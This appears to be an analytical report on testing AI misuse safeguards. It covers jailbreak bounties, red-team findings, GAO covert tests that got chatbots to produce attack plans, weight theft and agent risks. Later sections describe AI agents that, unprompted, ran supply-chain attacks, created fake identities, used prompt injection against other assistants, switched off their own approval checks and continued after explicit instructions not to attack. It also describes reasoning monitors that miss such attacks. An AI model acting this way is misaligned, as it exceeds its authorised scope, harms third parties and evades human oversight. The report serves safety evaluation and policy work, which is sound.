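Refusals, classifiers and identity checks prevent misuse only when they withstand attempts to bypass them, and none does so every time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that also runs the simulated network attacks. The UK government's December 2025 summary of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that safeguards were improving but that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Testers therefore try to measure how much work a bypass takes, how useful the resulting help is, and whether the developer notices.

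### What a test has to establish

A safeguard works if getting past it takes more effort or money than the likely attacker will spend, or if the developer notices the attacker in time to stop them. Whether it is good enough therefore depends on who is attacking. A safeguard that takes a specialist 40 hours to defeat, for example, will stop most angry teenagers but hardly any intelligence agencies.

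A safeguard that fails only after hundreds of attempts may be adequate if someone is watching the attempts, but poor if nobody is, because each attempt is another chance to catch the user. If, hypothetically, each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of getting the user banned, someone who needs 10 attempts has about an 82% chance of finishing before a ban, while someone who needs 200 has about a 2% chance. A banned user can open new accounts, but each one takes time and perhaps another false identity.

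Attackers can also share jailbreaks. If one person spends $10,000 on a jailbreak and passes it to 100 others, the average cost falls to about $100 per person. A test that measures only the first person's effort will overstate the protection unless the developer finds and blocks the jailbreak quickly.

Developers can also easily make a model robust by having it refuse too much. A model that refused every question about biology would pass any test of biological jailbreaks, but it would also block legitimate researchers. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. An early prototype of the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers, withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack, but it refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could not have used it in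 a product. Testers should therefore publish the rate of false refusals next to the rate of bypasses.

### Four ways to test

Expert red teams find many weaknesses quickly, because they know how safeguards usually fail and may have help from the developer. But the developer often knows who the testers are, so it learns little about whether its monitoring would have caught them. A task that takes an expert six hours may also take an amateur weeks, or the amateur may never be able to complete it.

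A public bounty pays anyone who breaks the safeguards, which brings in more people and more ideas. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version of its classifiers. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across a whole range of forbidden questions. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000. The bounty on its newest classifiers produced one serious jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. The weakness of a bounty is that someone who could earn more by selling a jailbreak, or who wants to use it, has no reason to take part.

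Government institutes can test models before release and have no product to sell. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, explains in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the team shares its findings with the company, which then tries to fix the problem and reports back. This cooperation gets flaws repaired, but it also means AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

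Covert testers use ordinary accounts without telling the company. This lets them test the whole service, including whether anyone notices them, under conditions close to those an attacker would face. But they have to infer which safeguard stopped them, and the company may not be able to reproduce what they did.

### Hours, breadth and quality

AISI often reports how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. Between two generations of models, that time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. This is good evidence that developers can make attacks much more laborious when they try, though several hours of work would not deter a determined professional.

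More recent results don't clearly continue the trend. The Star reports that in spring 2026 AISI's red team got the newest ChatGPT to provide hacking tips in about six hours. AISI had reported a time of several hours the previous year, but the two figures may concern different kinds of misuse and different testers, so they do not show that progress has stopped. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It replaces some of the expert's time with computing power, which an attacker can buy.

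A trick that extracts one answer about one chemical helps an attacker much less than one that works for every step of a plan, so breadth matters as well as time. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of either. AISI and the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents across several sectors. AISI says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens, including new universal jailbreaks, any one of which could be more dangerous than many minor failures.

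Average success rates can also understate the risk from persistent attackers. The Next Web describes tests in which researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tried to get information on biological weapons from 15 models. Their attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Even an 8% success rate gives an attacker who keeps trying a good chance of getting through eventually, as does Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks.

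The cost of a jailbreak is a more useful measure for comparing models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions in July 2026. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both be jailbroken for far less. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, which implies the cheapest jailbreak cost less than about $140.

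A lone extremist with little money may be unable to afford $14,000, but a ransomware gang that expects a six-figure payment would treat it as an ordinary business expense. The figure is a lower limit that reflects how hard FAR.AI tried, so the real price could be slightly or many times higher.

The last measure, the quality of the help, is the hardest to judge because almost any answer to a violent person could count as help under a broad enough definition. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN set up accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and asked 10 popular chatbots about planned attacks. The chatbots gave more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that about 75% of the responses gave "actionable assistance"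 and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%.

In one example of this assistance, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. School maps are easy to find and would add little to an attacker's abilities, but a chatbot still should not offer them after a question about school violence. The test is therefore much better evidence that some chatbots ignore obvious warning signs than that they make attacks easier.

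### The GAO's covert tests

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the most detailed official account of a covert test. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked it to examine the malicious use of AI. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO investigators tested the four most used generative AI platforms in spring 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

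After discussions with experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers cannot tell which company's product gave which answers. GAO also withheld its prompts and the ways it got past the safeguards.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Platform D |
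|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method suggested | Bomb in a vehicle | Bomb in a vehicle | Drone attack on the grid | Firearms attack on the grid |
| Target suggested | A specific hotel | A specific convention centre | Specific substations | Specific substations |
| Timing suggested | Exact date and time | Exact date and time | None | A season of the year |

All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past each platform's safeguards with common techniques. Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans as much as it safely could through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, one of the report's two lead officials, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT,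 Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

The plans contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, adds that one platform put roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have made some targets difficult to see. These errors would have hindered an attacker who trusted the model, but one who visited the site, as the investigators did, could have noticed them. GAO called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

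The companies' reactions during the tests may be more worrying than the plans. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether they did so for safety or in error. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* identifies these as the two platforms in the grid scenario. Deleting an answer after the user has read it doesn't take the information away. A late suspension can still help if the company looks into the account and the attack is months away, but a ban by itself would have left these investigators with a complete plan.

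### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift because it had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO writes on its summary page that the platforms turned information that was not new into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months", a claim about speed that it had no control group to support. MeriTalk reports in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so an amateur working alone might have taken longer.

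Anthropic is therefore right about uplift, but the objection doesn't change the finding that the safeguards failed. The models initially refused to give some of this information and then gave it to the same people. A comparison with a search engine would show only how much harm that failure could do.

GAO accepted Anthropic's other criticisms: that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the results captured a single point in time, and that they could not be used to rank the platforms. Even if the four tests are pooled, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of only about 40%. Still, one success on each platform is enough to show that its safeguards could fail.

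OpenAI argued that GAO's report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. GAO pointed to the report's description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that could be used in an attack. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies; Astra refused the prompts that had produced them.

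Three failures in 325 is less than 1%. If OpenAI's count is right, the test shows that an average failure rate is a poor measure of risk, because a few harmful answers can supply the missing pieces of a plan that the user has otherwise built from harmless ones. GAO may also have considered more of the responses harmful than OpenAI did.

The replay is weak evidence of how Astra would do in a new test. It repeated requests that the investigators had designed to work on an older model, but an attacker whom Astra refused would try something else, as the investigators did when refused. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no outsider has verified it. All four companies say their products have improved since the spring, which is plausible, but only another covert test could confirm it.

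SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, argued instead that it moderates accounts according to their risk, and that it considers the accounts GAO used, which were paid and based in the United States, less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be a sensible way to allocate moderators, but a domestic terrorist would also have an American account, and a subscription costs very little compared with the rest of an attack.

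GAO's results are consistent with FAR.AI's finding, a few months later, that two models were hard to break. FAR.AI tested newer models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, where developers have built their strongest safeguards. GAO's scenarios involved a conventional bomb, a drone and firearms, which fall outside the categories in most developers' frameworks. A company can have a pathogen classifier that is very hard to bypass and still rely mostly on the model's trained refusals when someone asks about a bomb.

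Walsh concluded more broadly, in a video interview that GAO produced, that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology", FedScoop reported. That is true of a single question but too pessimistic about a long conversation. GAO's investigators spent hours asking one platform after another for a target, a method and, in most cases, a date. A system that considered the whole conversation would not need to know the user's motive to conclude that something was wrong.

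### Failures outside the model

Every test described so far begins with someone typing a request into a chatbot, but a safeguard can also fail because the dangerous request never reaches it. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's threat report got help from two of the company's weakest models, which the stricter classifiers did not cover, so improving those classifiers would not have stopped him.

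Access controls decide who can use which model and with which protections, so a mistake in them can make a robust classifier irrelevant. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its access controls in its August 2026 Risk Report. A red team that only sends prompts to a public chatbot is not looking for this kind of failure. Finding it requires an ordinary security audit that lists every account, employee and internal system that can reach the model and checks that each has only the access it should.

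The most complete way to bypass the safeguards is to steal the model's weights (its trained parameters). The thief could run the model on their own hardware without classifiers, identity checks or monitoring, and could remove its trained refusals with a little further training. Jailbreak tests of the original service would not measure how easily the stolen copy could be misused.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It defines five levels of security by the attackers a company could withstand. The highest is meant to stop the most capable states even when the theft is one of their top priorities. RAND's researchers judged that reaching it would take years and would probably need help from government security agencies.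 Anthropic did not claim that its ASL-3 standard, which it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, would stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

This weakness matters more for some misuses than for others. A novice who wants a pathogen cannot break into a leading AI company and would need expensive computers to run a stolen model. A state that can steal the weights usually has its own hackers and biologists, so the model would add less to its abilities than to a novice's. But the state could use the model to do its existing work on a much larger scale. It could also pass the model to a criminal group or lose control of it, and the developer could not revoke it.

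### Judging the remaining risk

Some risk always remains while a model is available, so a developer has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. It can start with a threat model and estimate how many people would get past each safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. If 95% give up before finding a jailbreak, 50 find one. If monitoring stops 80% of those, 10 remain, and if one in a thousand of them can do the laboratory work, there would be an average of one successful attack per century.

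That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If only half of the 1,000 people gave up, the same calculation would give one attack every ten years. Multiplying the percentages also assumes that monitoring works equally well on everyone, but the 50 people who persisted are probably more careful than the 950 who gave up. If monitoring caught only 20% of those 50, 40 would remain, and the expected time between attacks would fall from 100 years to 25.

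Red teams can help estimate how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how many people will try or how patient they will be, and an announced test reveals little about monitoring. A developer therefore has to combine a few measurements with a lot of judgement. The resulting argument can still be useful if the developer states each assumption, because critics can then say which one they doubt. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that "any single protection can be defeated". That is the right place to start, but Anthropic should then show what happens if two protections fail together.

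A developer may also compare its model with others already on the market. FAR.AI's results lend this comparison some support, because an attacker who can break one leading model for a hundredth of what it costs to break another has little reason to choose the second. But the comparison holds only if the model that is cheaper to break is equally capable.

Company leaders make the final decision on whether to release a model, under the procedures in their frameworks. Outsiders can review parts of that decision. SecureBio examined the evidence for one of Anthropic's risk reports, AISI tests models and reports its findings, and US government scientists also test models before release. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the Trump administration extended the US programme to those three companies. But AISI cannot stop a release, and a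 company that disagrees with a reviewer can usually go ahead.

GAO normally recommends changes to government agencies, but it made no recommendations here because the platforms belong to private firms. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering whether to require more rigorous tests.

If Congress requires tests, some should be covert, and the companies should get a confidential account of what the testers did. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason not to publish its prompts, but withholding them from the company that has to fix the flaw would leave users no safer.

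## How misuse changes when AI systems can plan and act

The chatbots in GAO's tests produced attack plans, but a person would still have had to carry them out. An agent can do part of that work, such as opening accounts, sending messages and running code, and can try another route when one fails, with little human help between steps. One person can therefore attempt more, and needs less skill for each attempt. Agents also make misuse harder to recognise, because a user can state a goal and leave the harmful steps to the system.

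### Effects on the harm chain

Agents can raise every term in the harm chain, from the number of willing actors to the harm per success, but their clearest effect is to save labour. A fraudster who writes to his victims himself can keep only a few conversations going, whereas the studio behind the fake dating apps used software to run thousands. If one operator can run 20 operations in the time one used to take, and each is half as likely to succeed because the agent makes mistakes, he will still succeed ten times as often. The agent's mistakes protect potential victims only if failure sets the attacker back, for example when a clumsy intrusion alerts the defenders.

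Cheaper labour also makes crime worthwhile for more people and against more targets. Suppose a criminal has a one in 20 chance of extorting money from a firm he attacks. If each attack takes $10,000 of skilled work, he profits only if a successful extortion yields more than $200,000. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. That would lower the break-even point to $3,360, making even a small business such as a dental practice worth attacking. The $168 omits much of the cost of a real attack, since AISI had switched off the safeguards and the model started with access to the network. But even if getting in, avoiding detection and collecting the ransom raised the cost to $1,000, the criminal would break even at $20,000 per successful extortion.

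An agent also supplies skill that a novice lacks. When an exploit fails, an agent can read the error message and try again, whereas a novice using a chatbot has to work out why it failed and describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. The evidence is indirect, because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. But the models finished the range without human help, which suggests that a person using them in similar conditions would have little left to do.

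Speed can make an intrusion both more likely to succeed and more damaging. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. An intrusion of that length that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end on Saturday morning, and a company whose security staff work only weekdays would discover it on Monday.

Agents change misuse most where all of it can happen on a computer, as with hacking, fraud, harassment and propaganda. They change biological misuse less, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. An agent could order supplies and plan experiments, but it cannot grow cells unless someone connects it to equipment that can.

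### Why people still do much of the work

Agents still fail often. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. People easily talked the agent into bad deals. If a fraudster used an agent to negotiate with victims, they could do the same to it.

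That was in late 2025, and the models that solved AISI's hardest range are much more capable. But a simulated network has no people who haggle or become suspicious, so success there is weak evidence that an agent could run a business, honest or criminal, for a month.

Most known misusers also want help with preparation. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, far more used Claude to develop attack tools than to move through a victim's network. Those accounts date from before April 2026, so they are weak evidence of what attackers do with the strongest current agents. Attackers may also have a reason to carry out the later stages of an attack without AI, since a developer that notices an intrusion in progress can ban the account and warn the victim.

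### A stalker's file

Safeguards that judge one request at a time are poorly suited to agents, because harm can build up over many steps that each look innocent. Suppose a man wants to find a former partner who moved away to escape him. He gives a browsing agent her name, says he is organising a reunion, and asks it to find out what she is doing now.

| Lookup | Ordinary reason for it | What it adds to his file |
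|---|---|---|
| Her profile on a professional network | Checking a business contact | Her employer and city |
| The employer's address | Visiting for a meeting | Where she is on weekdays |
| Results of a local race | Finding a friend's time | Her running club |
| The club's calendar | Thinking of joining | Where she is on Tuesday evenings |
| A map of the area around the club | Planning a journey | The stations she might use |

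Every lookup is lawful and uses public information, but the combined results show where he could wait for her. He could have made the same searches himself, but the several evenings of work might have put him off. The agent does that work for him and can check for changes every week. He also never types the individual searches, so a filter that checks only his messages would miss them and find only what looks like planning for a reunion.

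A filter that looks at each step alone loses evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask an agent to look someone up is a stalker, and stalkers make each of these five lookups three times as often as other users do. A single lookup raises the probability that the user is a stalker from 0.01% to 0.03%. If the lookups are independent pieces of evidence, all five together multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability to about 2.4%. That is still too low to justify blocking everyone who makes all five lookups, because the system would block about 41 honest users for every stalker.

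Suppose he then asks for a timetable of when she is likely to be alone, a request that stalkers make 100 times as often as others. A system with access to only this request would estimate the probability that he is a stalker at about 1%. With a record of the five lookups as well, it would estimate about 71%.

Several research groups are trying to build monitors that look at a whole run in this way. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, treats a run as a series of steps, each with an action and what the agent observed afterwards. Its guard model judges whether the agent behaved unsafely at any point, even if the final answer is harmless. Earlier guard models mostly judged the last message in a conversation, so they could miss an agent that deleted a company's records and then wrote a harmless-looking summary.

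The guard model also identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could result. The remedy depends on the source. An unauthorised payment might come from a criminal user, from instructions hidden in a web page the agent read (an attack called prompt injection), or from the model's own error, and banning the user makes sense only in the first case.

Checking each step in the run for safety would not catch the stalker, because no step in his file is unsafe by itself. The monitor would have to evaluate the steps together, and even then it would fail if he spread the lookups over several companies' agents. To catch someone who returns every few weeks, a developer would have to keep long records of what its users look up about other people, even though nearly all of those users have good reasons. Developers should probably keep such records only for searches about private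 individuals, and delete them after a few months.

### Agents given harmful tasks

AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure whether agents would carry out harmful requests. It gives a model a set of tools and a task whose harmful purpose may be only implicit. Its best-known results are old and do not describe current models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with a general-purpose one. These results showed that training a model to refuse harmful questions did not guarantee that it would refuse harmful tasks. For example, a model might decline to explain malware but still run a command that downloads and launches it.

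If a test counts only completed harmful tasks, an agent that refuses a task gets the same score as one that accepts it and then gets stuck. As models improve, scores should stay low for agents that refuse but rise for those that only lacked the ability. Testers should therefore publish refusals and failures separately.

Li and colleagues found 40 tests of agent safety published between 2023 and early 2026. They ran twelve models on four of these tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is reasonable because the four tests covered different risks, including harmful requests and prompt injection, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still follow instructions hidden in a web page. But a developer can't show that its agent is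 safe in general by publishing one good score.

Developers' newer tests use more realistic browsers and office software. OpenAI reports that Astra, when working as an agent, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests to commit fraud or help plan a violent attack. It also found Astra less likely to make unauthorised transactions or get around access controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

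That is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. If customers gave agents like this a million similar tasks a day, the same rate would produce more than 600 serious flags. Real tasks may be easier or harder than the simulated ones, and OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Tools that act

An agent can do only what its tools allow. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by what they let an agent do, and human experts agreed with its decisions 81% of the time.

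| What the tool lets an agent do | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Read or observe, such as searching a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reason, such as running a calculation | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Act, such as editing a file or sending an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Tools that can act make up only about a third of the total but nearly two thirds of downloads, up from 27% in November 2024. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because someone who installs a software package may never use most of the tools in it. Stein could also match downloads to only about a fifth of the packages that contain the tools. About 90% of the downloads were for software development, where the typical action is editing a file. The study is therefore good evidence that people increasingly want agents that change things, but it doesn't measure how often those changes do harm.

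The number of packages with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These tools are more worrying than file editors because a payment, particularly in cryptocurrency, can be impossible to reverse.

One safeguard is to give an agent only the tools its task requires. For example, a travel agent that can search for flights but cannot make payments will not be able to spend money from a bank account. This safeguard is becoming harder to apply because general-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser, are becoming more common. Stein found that they grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Removing an agent's payment tool achieves little if the agent can still open the bank's website, and an agent that can download useful files through a browser can also download malware.

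Restrictions on an agent's tools also depend on who sets them. A company can stop its employees' agents from sending money, but a criminal who runs an agent on his own computer chooses its permissions himself. The only other limits are those set by the model's developer and by the websites the agent visits.

Websites could apply such limits more easily if they knew when a visitor was an agent. Stein mentions proposals for agent IDs, which would distinguish agents from people. A dating site might then label automated profiles, and a shop might limit how many accounts one operator's agents can open. Criminals would leave the ID off, so IDs would mainly help sites trust the agents that carry them and treat other automated traffic with more suspicion. IDs that revealed the person behind the agent would also harm some users, such as a woman who uses an agent to find a refuge and doesn't want every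 website she consults to know her name.

### Asking before acting

Stein also suggests that developers and regulators could require a human to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers. This protects well against an agent's mistakes, but poorly against misuse if the misuser is the one approving the action. The stalker would confirm every lookup, so the confirmation has to come from someone else. For example, a bank can call the account holder before a large payment, and the maintainer of a software project can review code before accepting it.

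The benefit of a gate that hands risky decisions to a person also depends on the underlying model. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, applied such a gate to recordings of seven models attempting 208 AgentHarm scenarios. It increased refusals for the two models that had already refused more than 80% of harmful tasks, in one case from 84.1% to 90.9%, and made no difference for the other five. Almohammadi and colleagues had designed the gate for other purposes, such as care of the elderly, and applied it only after the runs had finished. Their result is still a reason not to treat human approval as a substitute for a well-trained model.

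An agent may even turn off the approval requirement. In one of the flagged cases that Socket describes, Astra enabled every available action, switched off approval for each one, and then scheduled an automated task. Agents should therefore have no access to the setting that controls approvals.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Some agents have attacked outsiders without being told to. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The incident involved more than 1,000 agents, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

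AISI had its own incident that same month, while comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target uses. It submitted the code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with a prompt injection.

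AISI then tested how common this behaviour was. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a hard hacking challenge on a specified network. The scenarios typically began with a summary of failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers, websites and people, so the agents could not harm anyone. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block such attacks.

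In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Astra typically found that the target used a component with the same name as an open-source project, wrote malicious code for that project, and invented an identity to submit it under. Many runs ended earlier because Astra could not get past a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, or could not obtain a disposable email address. Astra's rate would probably have been higher with more time.

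Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A confirmation step does not provide a safeguard if a script answers the question. In the original version of these scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs. In some of these runs, it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably had not written the reply.

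The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra would attack strangers in normal use, because OpenAI's classifiers might have stopped many of the attacks and Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. An agent that treats its victims as fictional may behave better towards real ones. But Astra sometimes attacked targets that its reasoning had described as probably real, and in every case it went beyond the task it had been given.

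The follow-up tested eight models on the same kind of scenario.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
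| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it stopped only when it got stuck, so a more capable version may go further. Anthropic's newer models had low rates and better reasons for stopping, but they were much more likely to recognise that the scenario was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

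They also replayed the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. It often justified itself with bad inferences, for example that the maintainer must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant.

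### Where misuse and misalignment meet

Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, these attacks were misalignment, since no user wanted them. But a user who wanted an attack could exploit the same tendency. Suppose a businessman wants a competitor's confidential price list. If he asks an agent to break into the competitor's network, a classifier may block him. Instead, he gives the agent a browser and a terminal, asks for the price list by Friday, "whatever it takes", and never asks how the agent got it. His request contains nothing obviously harmful. If he knew that the agent might break in and hoped that it would, this is effectively misuse, but his message is poor evidence of what he knew.

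The same defences have to work whether a user directs an intrusion or an agent starts one unprompted, because the victim's network needs protection either way. OpenAI seems to accept this. Its system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes strengthening the company's security against both "malicious misuse by human actors" and unauthorised behaviour by the model. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation.

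A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss an attack when faulty reasoning makes the attack look acceptable. Anthropic had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in which, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour for this reason. A monitor for agents should therefore check claims such as "this target is simulated" against what the agent has observed. The same check would help against a person who falsely tells the agent that he has permission.

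### Responsibility for a loose instruction

Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to improve the restaurant's online rating and leaves it running overnight. By morning the agent has opened 30 accounts, used 20 of them to praise the restaurant, and used the rest to accuse a competitor of causing food poisoning. The owner didn't ask for any of this, but he let the agent work unsupervised. The company that sold him the agent allowed it to open accounts without approval. The model's developer may have known from its tests that the model sometimes invents identities to reach a goal.

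Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The EU AI Act divides duties among those who develop a model, build a system on it and deploy that system. It was written on the assumption that these roles are clear and that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent that chooses its own methods fits neither assumption well. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to systems classed as high-risk, which would probably not include a general office assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues find that malicious use of agents gets relatively little attention in the Act. The accompanying Code of Practice has much more extensive requirements, but it is voluntary and applies to the developers of the underlying models, so the company that sold the restaurant owner his agent may have few specific duties.

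A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party knew and could have prevented. The developer should answer for a tendency it had found but not disclosed, and the seller for letting the agent open accounts without asking. The owner's share depends on his instructions and on what he does next. If he had told the agent not to post anything, he would have a strong defence, since even explicit limits did not always stop Astra. If he reads the posts in the morning and leaves them up, he becomes responsible for them. If he gives the same instruction again the following week, he is misusing the agent, whatever its wording.

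Courts could apply such a rule only if they knew what the owner had asked for, which permissions the agent had and what it did overnight. The seller is best placed to record this, and the law should require sellers to do so for any agent that can open accounts, publish or spend money.

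## Forecasts of which misuse risks will grow

Forecasters broadly agree that AI will increase hacking and fraud over the next few years. They disagree much more about biological weapons, and few give dates for surveillance or nuclear misuse. Forecasters either extend a measured trend in what models can do or ask experts for their judgement. Both kinds of forecast depend on how fast AI improves. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

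### Extending a trend

The best-documented trend comes from AISI's short cyber tasks. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. AISI fits an exponential curve to the strongest models of each period to estimate how quickly the length doubles. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months, which it revised to 4.7 months in February 2026. Data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

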